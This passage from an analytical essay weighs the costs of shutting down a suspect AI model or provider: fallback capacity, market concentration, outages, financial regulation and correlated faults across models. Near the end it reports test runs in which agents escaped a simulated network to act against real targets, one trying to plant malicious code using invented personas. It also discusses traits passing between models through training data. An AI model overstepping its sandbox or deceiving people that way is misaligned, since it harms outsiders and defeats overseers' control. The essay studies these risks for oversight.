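The payments company also lost its substitute for the model when its analysts left. After that, a plan to "revert to manual review" would not have reduced the $50 million cost of stopping the model. Such a plan is dangerous because managers and regulators may count on it and let the company rely on the model more heavily than they otherwise would.

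Shelby's framework is an argument with invented examples, and nobody has yet shown that firms that follow it recover faster. The claim about paper fallbacks is also slightly too strong, because a written list of which systems use a model, who can switch them and which suppliers have passed security checks would save days even if nobody had practised with it. The Department of Health and Human Services had to ask its divisions for that information after disabling Claude.

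Real fallbacks are expensive because they keep the cost that AI was supposed to remove. Analysts who spend most of the year watching a model work still need salaries, and a competitor that lays off its analysts can charge less. A company could save money by keeping a small team for the riskiest payments and using a second AI model for the rest. It could also have the analysts screen a share of ordinary payments every week, which keeps them in practice and lets the company check the model. The company can find out whether the team is large enough by switching the model off for an afternoon.

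## Whether other providers can take the load

When the payments company switches its model off for an afternoon to test its fallback, the second supplier gains one customer for a few hours. If a whole provider were shut down, all its customers would need a substitute on the same day. Whether they all found one would depend on how much work the provider had been doing and how much spare capacity its rivals had.

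### How use divides among providers

Ramp, an American expense-management software company, can see which AI companies its business customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of them paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. OpenAI had led in January, with 35.9% to Anthropic's 19.5% and Google's 4.5%, according to Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026).

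Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist. Ramp has no obvious stake in which AI company wins, though publishing the figures advertises its data. The figures show who pays for AI but not how much they use it, and they lean heavily towards American companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*.

In February, Kharazian found that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. Combined with the January figures, this means that about 82% of Anthropic's customers also had an account with OpenAI, but only 45% of OpenAI's customers had one with Anthropic. If Anthropic had stopped that month, 3.5% of businesses would have lost it without having an OpenAI account to turn to, compared with 19.9% in the reverse case.

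The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers probably hasn't shrunk since. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* says that the share of businesses paying for any AI had only just passed 50% in April. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares total almost 67%, so roughly 16% or more of businesses must still have been paying both.

Kharazian suggests two explanations for the overlap. Businesses may be trying Anthropic as a second supplier and will eventually drop one of the two, which would leave them without a backup. Or the engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. The company would then keep both accounts, but the sales team's model may not be connected to anything the engineers use.

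Larger companies spread their business across more providers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on AI models at about 56%. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both. a16z invests in AI companies and profits when their valuations rise, so its account of the market deserves some caution.

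A second account lets a company send requests to another provider. It doesn't reserve any chips to answer them.

### How much work a shutdown would displace

Suppose four providers handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all AI use, and that a dangerous fault is equally likely to arise in any unit of use. There is then a 40% chance that the fault arises at the largest provider, and stopping that provider displaces 40% of use. The same reasoning applies to the others, so the expected share of use that a provider-level shutdown displaces is

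L = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of provider i. For these four providers, L is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. For five providers of equal size it is 0.20. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is.

The assumption about where faults arise is plausible, since a more heavily used model has more chances to do harm and more people who might notice. But a fault in training could be just as likely at a small company as at a large one. The expected displacement would then be the average share, which is 25% with the four unequal providers and still 20% with the five equal ones. Concentration would make less difference on average, though the worst case would still be the loss of 40%.

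The a16z spending figures work in this formula, but Ramp's percentages don't, because they count a business twice if it pays two providers. OpenAI's 56% share of spending contributes 0.31, and the total is between 0.31 and 0.51, depending on how the other suppliers divide the rest. If spending is a fair guide to use, a provider-level shutdown would displace at least 31% of large companies' AI use on average.

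### How much the others could absorb

Displaced work isn't lost if other providers have room for it. Let total demand be 1, let s be the share of the provider that stops, and let u be the utilisation of the others, meaning the fraction of their capacity that is already busy. The others were serving 1 − s of demand, so their full capacity is (1 − s)/u. They can serve everybody only if that is at least 1, which means

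u ≤ 1 − s

If the provider serving 40% of demand stops and the others are already using 85% of their capacity, the others can serve 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of total demand. The other 29% goes unserved. The table gives the unserved share for other cases.

| Share of the stopped provider | Others 60% busy | Others 75% busy | Others 85% busy | Others 95% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
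| 20% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| 30% | 0% | 7% | 18% | 26% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 29% | 37% |

The real shortfall would be larger than these figures, which are based on two false assumptions: that customers would spread themselves perfectly over the remaining providers, and that every provider can serve every customer.

Concentration increases unserved work more than the sum of squares suggests. If the other providers are 85% busy and faults are again equally likely per unit of use, the expected unserved share is 18% in the market with four unequal providers and 6% in the market with five equal ones. Moving from the first market to the second cuts displaced work by a third but unserved work by two-thirds, because spare capacity covers small shutdowns completely and large ones only in part.

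For the payments company, a 29% chance that the second supplier turns it away would raise the expected cost of stopping its model from $5 million to about $18 million. Its threshold for stopping would rise from 1% to 3.6%, so it would act in April instead of March.

Providers could keep more machines idle, but a provider that runs its machines at 60% of capacity needs 42% more of them than one that does the same work at 85%. It would pay for the extra machines every day, while the main benefit would go to a rival's customers if the rival stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe shortages of AI chips and memory, so providers can't simply buy more machines once a crisis starts.

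Easy switching leaves each customer better prepared but makes the surge more abrupt. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the switching costs between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding tool Codex as minimal. Customers who can move in a minute will all arrive together, whereas a move that took a month would give rivals that long to find more machines.

### Deciding whose work goes first

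The kind of work that goes unserved matters as much as the amount. Suppose 30% of the work at every provider is urgent, such as screening payments or checking medicine doses, and the rest can wait. In the 40% shutdown with the other providers 85% busy, those providers could handle 71% of all the work, more than twice the urgent share.

Whether urgent work gets that capacity depends on how the surviving providers allocate it. If they serve their existing customers first, their spare capacity is only 10.6% of total demand, while 40% of demand has lost its provider. If they allocated the spare capacity first-come, first-served, they would turn away about 74% of the displaced urgent work. If they gave it only to urgent requests, they would turn away about 12% of that work. To serve all of it, they would have to interrupt their own customers' less urgent work, such as image generation, even though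 those customers have paid and done nothing wrong.

A provider also can't easily tell which requests are urgent, and customers in a queue have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI already sells a faster service called Priority Processing, but it ranks customers by what they pay, so a trading firm could outrank a hospital. O'Brien and colleagues imagined a list of approved customers that included emergency services and energy firms, which seems a better model. Somebody would have to draw up the list before the shutdown, and several competing providers would have to honour it.

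Delaying some work until night would also help, because demand rises and falls. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that outage complaints about Microsoft's Copilot cluster on weekdays, when offices use it. If other services follow the same pattern, a provider that is 85% busy on average might have no spare capacity on a Tuesday morning but plenty on a Sunday.

### Why stopping one model is easier

These calculations apply to shutting down a whole provider. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it still had the chips that had been running the model and could load Opus 4.8 onto them to serve the displaced customers. Opus 4.8 is half the price, which suggests that it needs less computing power per request, although prices don't always reflect costs. Switching back to it may therefore have increased Anthropic's spare capacity.

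If a whole provider stops, its machines sit idle while its customers wait for capacity at other providers. A cloud company that owns those machines could rent them to a rival, but the rival would first have to sign a contract, load its own models and make sure its software runs on those chips, which would take days at best. So if responders suspect only one model, they can avoid most of the capacity problem by stopping that model and leaving the provider's older ones running, as long as those are safe.

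### When users move and the next provider fails

Nobody has yet shut down a leading AI provider for all its customers, so the closest evidence comes from accidents and from users who left in protest. In early March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to let American defence networks use its models, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Many switched to Claude, which topped the app store rankings. Claude then had an outage that began at about 5 am Eastern Time on a Monday and lasted until later that morning, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. *Claude AI outages highlight ongoing internet infrastructure challenges* reports two disruptions within 24 hours that month, which Anthropic blamed on a rapid rise in demand, difficulty expanding its infrastructure, and bottlenecks in its login system.

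This was a mild test compared with a shutdown, because ChatGPT was still working and people left it by choice over several days. But even a small share of a large provider's customers can add a lot to a smaller provider's load. If a provider with 40% of use loses 5% of its customers to a rival with 10%, the rival's load goes up by a fifth. Spare chips alone would not have been enough, because there was also trouble with logins, and users can't reach a chip if they can't log in.

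Ookla, which measures network performance, counted the days when users' complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median. Four large AI apps had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two. The measure exaggerates problems at a fast-growing service, because new users in March will produce more complaints than the median for the quarter. Even so, a company that planned to move from ChatGPT to Claude that winter was relying on a service that had serious trouble on 39 days out of 90.

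The pattern had already appeared in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all went down on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity blamed a surge in requests. An obvious but unproven explanation is that users were switching from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's incident reports show what happens when traffic exceeds capacity within a single company. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI lost some model capacity because a scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, and several models returned errors for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). In July, a mistaken settings change sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of OpenAI's capacity, and ChatGPT became unavailable to affected users for about 40 minutes. Engineers fixed the problem by sending the traffic back to the normal machines, which would not be possible if the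 whole provider were shut down.

### One morning in September

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. Claude's errors began at 6:23 am Pacific Time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok went down at about 6:30 for three and a half hours. Its maker, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "compute partners", other companies that rent its machines. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error began keeping some users out of ChatGPT and Codex at 7:43. OpenAI fixed the error at about 8:17 but then had a second spell of problems.

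Public reporting that week did not confirm that users leaving Grok and Claude overloaded ChatGPT, so the outage should not be counted as a case of one provider's customers overloading another. Some people on X had suggested that the Memphis outage took down Grok and Claude, and that their users then overwhelmed ChatGPT. The order of events fits, and International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* notes that ChatGPT drew more than 340,000 complaints on the outage tracker Downdetector, its most in over a year. But complaints rise when a popular service breaks for any reason. OpenAI gave a routing error as the cause, and its July incident shows that such an error can overload a service without any extra users.

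The evidence for a link between the Grok and Claude outages is stronger. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre, and Claude's errors started within minutes of Grok's. Anthropic said only that it had an "infrastructure issue". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that neither company had said whether the two outages were connected. The big cloud companies and the network company Cloudflare all reported normal service.

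Customers with a fallback fared differently depending on what it was. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had problems anyway and blamed Grok and Claude. International Business Times Australia lists Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the Claude models with errors, while ITPro lists Opus 5 and two newer ones. If the first list is right, a customer who fell back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 gained nothing. Gemini mostly kept working, but Google reported trouble that day with newly created API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, and a company signing up with Google in an emergency would have needed one.

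Notebookcheck describes a day when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all faltered while Gemini kept running. A customer with Gemini as the second provider would have been fine, so the article's conclusion that signing up with two providers is "not a safe plan" seems too harsh. But a customer needs to know what the two providers share.

### Shared machines and hidden suppliers

Market shares cover the companies that sell AI but can leave out the companies that supply their infrastructure, so two AI providers may be less independent than they look. Anthropic, for example, uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceXAI, some of which also compete with it.

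This could turn a small shutdown into a large one. Suppose a provider with 10% of use stops, and the others are 85% busy. According to the table, the others can absorb all of its work. But suppose the stopped provider also owns 15% of the machines that the others run on, and the order shuts its data centres too. The remaining capacity then covers only 90% of total demand. These figures are invented because the relevant contracts are private. Responders could avoid this by ordering the provider to stop its own models but keep running the machines that other providers rent from it, as long as they trust it to operate the data centres.

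A cloud company can also be a single point of failure without doing anything wrong. If five providers rent from the same cloud, an order or accident that stops the cloud stops all five. If only one of the five stops, the other four will compete for the cloud's spare chips to take on its load.

Customers may not know which provider they depend on. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimates that more than half of companies' 2025 spending on generative AI went to applications rather than models and infrastructure. Many of those applications send their users' requests to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A law firm that buys one product for research and another for contracts may think it has two AI suppliers when both products use Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs similarly depended on Claude through a security product.

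Separate products from one provider can fail together. On 2 June 2026, a settings change at OpenAI overloaded a shared internal system and disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API for up to two and a quarter hours. In another incident, OpenAI made a routing change that was incompatible with an internal service, and all three products failed again. An older model from the same provider is therefore a good substitute when responders deliberately withdraw the newer one, but a poor one when the provider's own systems break.

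### Open-weight models as a reserve

A published model can substitute for one that is switched off only if there are enough chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of chip memory, plus more for every conversation in progress. A dental practice couldn't afford the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, but a bank could, at least for its most urgent work.

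The best open models also trail the best closed ones by a margin that depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability by British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

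Those gaps are large for a company that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own software, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the models summarise letters or answer customers. The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the public versions may have a smaller lead on security tasks.

Companies that don't want to buy chips can rent access to an open-weight model. Kharazian found that platforms selling cheap open models were among the fastest-growing suppliers on Ramp in the spring. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* says that the growth in business use of Chinese models "may be overrated" and hasn't visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. Platforms of this size plan for their present customers, so if OpenAI stopped tomorrow, they would reach capacity just as other providers would.

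After a provider-level shutdown, the cloud company that owns the idle machines could load an open-weight model onto them without asking a competitor for its parameters, as it would have to for a rival's closed model. This would recover much of the benefit of a model-level shutdown, because the machines that had served the displaced customers could serve them again. The cloud company would have to store the model file beforehand, check that the model runs well on those chips, and give customers an address for their requests. It would also have to be sure that the suspect provider no longer had any control over the machines.

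### What financial regulators say

Banks and insurers have rules for coping with the loss of a supplier, and their regulators have begun to apply them to AI. Shelby describes how this has happened in Britain. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in November 2024, found that about three-quarters of financial firms were using AI. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee named reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible risk to the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, the FCA began a review of AI in retail finance that raised the same concern about dominant infrastructure companies.

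British rules on operational resilience require a firm to identify its important services, set the longest disruption each can tolerate, and show that it could stay within that limit in a "severe but plausible" scenario. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. The sudden loss of an AI provider surely counts as plausible after June 2026.

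These duties fall on each firm separately, and Shelby argues that a firm can neither see a dependency that the whole sector shares nor fix it with its own controls. Suppose ten banks use the same AI provider and name the same second supplier as their fallback. Each bank tests the switch on a different weekend, and every test succeeds. But the second supplier can serve only three of them at once. If all ten needed it on the same day, seven would have no fallback, even though each had accurately recorded a successful test.

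A 2023 British law could help with this problem. It lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability, which puts the supplier under the regulators' supervision. Shelby notes that commentators expect the designations to include large AI and cloud companies. A supervisor could then count how many banks have named the same fallback supplier and compare the total with the supplier's spare capacity. It could ask some banks to choose another supplier, or ask the supplier to reserve capacity for them and charge for it. A bank that pays for a reservation has a claim on particular machines, which is more useful in a crisis than only having an account with the supplier.

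## Whether different models go wrong together

Reserving machines with a second supplier does not help if its model has the same fault that made responders stop the first one. The formula for stopping a model accounts for this with s, the probability that stopping the model removes the danger. To estimate s, responders need to know how likely the substitute is to be faulty given that the suspect model is, which can be far higher than the substitute's chance of being faulty in general.

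Suppose each of two models has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, both models are faulty 1% of the time, and a customer who finds a fault in one has a 90% chance that the other is sound. But if the substitute is faulty in 60% of the cases where the first model is, both are faulty 6% of the time, and switching helps only 40% of the time. An auditor who examined only the substitute would miss this difference, because its own risk is 10% in both cases.

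Models can go wrong together even if they share no code. Suppose every company trains its models by the same method, and there is a one-in-six chance that the method is unsound. Each model has a 60% chance of being faulty if the method is unsound, and no chance otherwise. Each model's overall chance of being faulty is then 10%, but finding a fault in one would prove that the method is unsound and raise every other model's chance to 60%.

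With s at 0.4, the payments company's threshold for making its $5 million switch rises from 1% to 2.5%. It still acts in March, when the probability of danger is 3%, and would do so unless the substitute shared the fault in more than two-thirds of cases. A cheap switch can therefore be worth trying even if it will probably fail. The decision is more sensitive to s when the switch is expensive. The threshold for the $20 million switch to a poorly matched model rises from 4% to 10%, so the company waits until June instead of April.

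### What extra providers cost

Adding providers makes it less likely that all of them are faulty and more likely that at least one is. The table uses an assumed 5% chance of a fault at each provider. The "shared cause" columns reuse the example of the common training method, now with a one-in-twelve chance that it is unsound.

| Providers | At least one faulty, independent | All faulty, independent | At least one faulty, shared cause | All faulty, shared cause |
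|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 8.2% | 0.65% |

If providers' faults are independent, going from two providers to five more than doubles the chance that responders will face a crisis, but each crisis would be smaller. If the providers have equal market shares, the expected share of AI use that is faulty stays at 5% however many providers there are.

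Whether that is a good trade depends on the danger. If a faulty model misjudges loans, the damage grows with the number of loans it handles, so diversity doesn't increase the average damage, and it prevents the case where every lender is wrong at once. But a misaligned model that can copy itself to other computers might do as much damage with a fifth of the market as with all of it. For that danger, the relevant figure is the 22.6% chance that at least one of the five providers goes wrong.

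A shared cause makes crises rarer but much worse. All five providers are faulty at the same time about 20,000 times as often as they would be if their faults were independent. Customers would also have little warning, because years without trouble at any provider look the same whether the faults are independent or not.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers have long used spare parts to make machines reliable. This works well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare copies don't automatically protect against mistakes in software design. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. One proposed remedy was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the majority answer.

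In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

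All but four of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

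One of these faults shows why the conditional probability depends on which program is under suspicion. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student used the angle between the points but forgot that it can be either 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, and whenever the better version failed, so did the worse one. Switching from the worse version to the better one would therefore have helped in 84% of the cases where the worse one failed, while switching from the better to the worse would never have helped.

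Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that writing several versions of a program may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

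Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

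Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. Among the 158 pairs that came from different tools and in which both programs had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, while 50 showed no tendency to fail together. A substitute from another company therefore tended to have either the same bug or failures unrelated to the original's, a split that an average would hide. In the usual bug, the program drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a customer who happened to have Codex as the fallback would have had a working program.

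Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit more broadly, across twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

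The programs in that study were more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. This is a problem for targeted shutdown, because a dangerous fault that has survived a company's testing will probably appear only in unusual circumstances.

### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on exam questions when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

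Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, but in the set of 71 the difference was only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about five points if either model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. This makes it harder to choose a fallback, because the rival model that does the work best may also be the one whose mistakes most resemble the suspect model's.

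Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree a lot anyway. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means that the models are as different as independent ones would be, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes account of how confident each model was. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

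Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two results may be compatible. Strong programs lack the simple bugs that weak ones share, whereas the exam questions that strong models still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question whose official answer was B and for which all four models tested chose D. Either way, it is too early to say that better models always fail together more.

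Faulty answer keys can't fully explain the correlations, which also appear in forecasting, where the outcome of an event settles the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions about future events whose outcomes were known by the time of scoring. The models' errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 among the errors of 15 small models, after limiting the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, too few to be the main cause. Errors were no more alike among models from the same family than among other models.

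A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent models:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is how many models there are and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. Five models that sorted software packages in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) were worth about 1.6. A market with five equal providers has an effective number of five if one counts only their shares, but with a correlation of 0.40 it has about two.

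A customer may be able to choose a better fallback by measuring how models differ than by relying on company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measured this for 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, as a computer compresses a file. If two models' answers shrink more when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. After a correction for how often each character appears, the pairs that shared the least had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers in unrelated exams as the pairs that shared the most. Comparing the meaning of the answers didn't predict this at all. But the result is a correlation over many pairs, and nobody has yet used it to choose a fallback and checked how that fallback performed.

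All these studies concern mistakes, and agreement on wrong test answers is not evidence of shared goals. Two students who both think that Sydney is the capital of Australia have probably heard the same thing, but that doesn't suggest they have the same ambitions. The 0.40 from the forecasting study is therefore not an estimate of the correlation between dangerous faults. The studies do show that separate companies can unintentionally produce the same defect, so independence is a poor default assumption. They are also direct evidence about faults that are themselves mistakes, such as a blind spot in fraud screening.

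Better data on dangerous faults may be a long way off. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that programs fail independently if those programs almost never fail. Dangerous faults in leading AI models are also rare, and there are only a handful of these models to observe.

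### Agents from two companies in one test

The closest thing to evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It reports that on 4 August two independent testers disclosed new cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models had tried to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully.

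One of the testers was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that AISI set for AI agents on a simulated network, using seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent went outside the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

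These runs can support the view that the models have a common tendency. Competing companies trained the two models, and under the same pressure both did something nobody had asked for. AISI's explanation is that the agents kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and some of the ways they found were harmful. Any company that trains agents to persist at hard tasks could get the same result. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes that serious misalignment in one developer's model is evidence about every developer's models. It says developers should explain why they don't expect the same problem in their own models, since the theoretical causes aren't specific to one company's training.

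The same runs can also support the view that the models are very different. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), so switching from Mythos 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut the rate by a factor of seven. If all the runs were independent and the two models were equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would do worse by at least this much about 2% of the time. The runs weren't quite independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used. None of the other five models misbehaved, but they had only 44 runs between them, which is too few to rule out similar misbehavior by any one of them.

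*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) offers some broader support for the second view. It tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found a general factor behind much of the variation in their behaviour, a little like general intelligence in people. Models that do badly on one kind of alignment test therefore tend to do badly on others, which gives a customer some basis for preferring one substitute to another. Nearly all the models scored well on a few behaviours, including avoiding deliberate underperformance in tests, so the scenarios didn't distinguish between them on those.

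Which view matters more for a shutdown depends on how the harm adds up. If every bad run does a little damage, moving the work from Mythos 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would remove 86% of the damage, so s is about 0.86. If a single bad run could be catastrophic, a company with ten thousand runs of this kind a day would still have about 290 bad ones after the move, down from about 2,100, so moving the work would not be enough.

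The two models may have misbehaved in similar ways partly because AISI gave them the same flawed test. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. That mistake doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI warns that it can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and that it isn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

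### How faults pass from one model to another

Two models are most alike when one was built from the other. Kim and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama that can read images gave the same wrong answer as the earlier text-only Llama Meta built it from on 97% of the questions both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, so a customer who bought both would have had good reason to count them as separate suppliers.

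One model can also inherit traits from another through training data. Companies often train a model on text written by another model, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. In an experiment on what researchers call subliminal learning, a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes began to say that cats were its favourite animal. A filter that searched the data for mentions of cats would have found none. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which describes this work, attributes the effect in its title to LoRA, a common and less expensive way to retrain a model. If that is right, the effect may be less of a worry when companies train models in full. Ordinary copying would remain a risk, because a student trained on visibly bad answers will pick up bad habits from them.

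AI-written code could also make different models go wrong together. If a company uses its model to write the software that trains the next one, a bug in that software can remain after the first model is replaced. It might, for example, reward the new model for answers that only look correct. Rival companies could end up with the same bug if they use the same coding model. This could happen even with different coding models, given how many separate agents made the same mistake about circles.

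The best fallback therefore depends on where the fault came from. In the table, "clean" means free of that particular fault.

| Source of the fault | Older version | Sibling from the same company | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent update to the suspect model | Clean | Clean, unless it got the same update | Clean |
| The base model that the company started from | Clean if it has a different base | Faulty if it has the same base | Usually clean |
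| The company's own training methods | Faulty if the methods are old enough | Probably faulty | Probably clean |
| Data or methods that all companies use | Possibly faulty | Possibly faulty | Possibly faulty |
| The suspect model's output or code | Clean | Faulty if it learned from them | Faulty if it learned from them |

Only in the last row is an older version clearly safer than a rival's model. A model finished in January can't have learned from one that appeared in June, but a rival's August model might have. In the third row, the rival's model is safer. Responders often won't know which row applies, so an older version and a rival's model make a better pair of fallbacks than two rivals' models. Sceptics of targeted shutdown expect misalignment to fall in the fourth row. For faults in that row, the most promising fallback may be a model too weak to do much harm, or no AI at all.

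### Checking the substitute for the same fault

Once responders know what the suspect model did wrong, they can reduce the 60% risk of a shared fault by testing whether the substitute does the same. Suppose a test catches four out of five models that have the fault and never flags a sound one. Out of 100 crises, 60 substitutes share the fault, and 12 of those pass the test along with the 40 sound ones. A substitute that passes has a 12 in 52 (23%) chance of sharing the fault, so s rises from 0.4 to 0.77. The payments company's threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.3%. Such a test can also show that switching would achieve little, as Anthropic's tests of other models suggested in June 2026.

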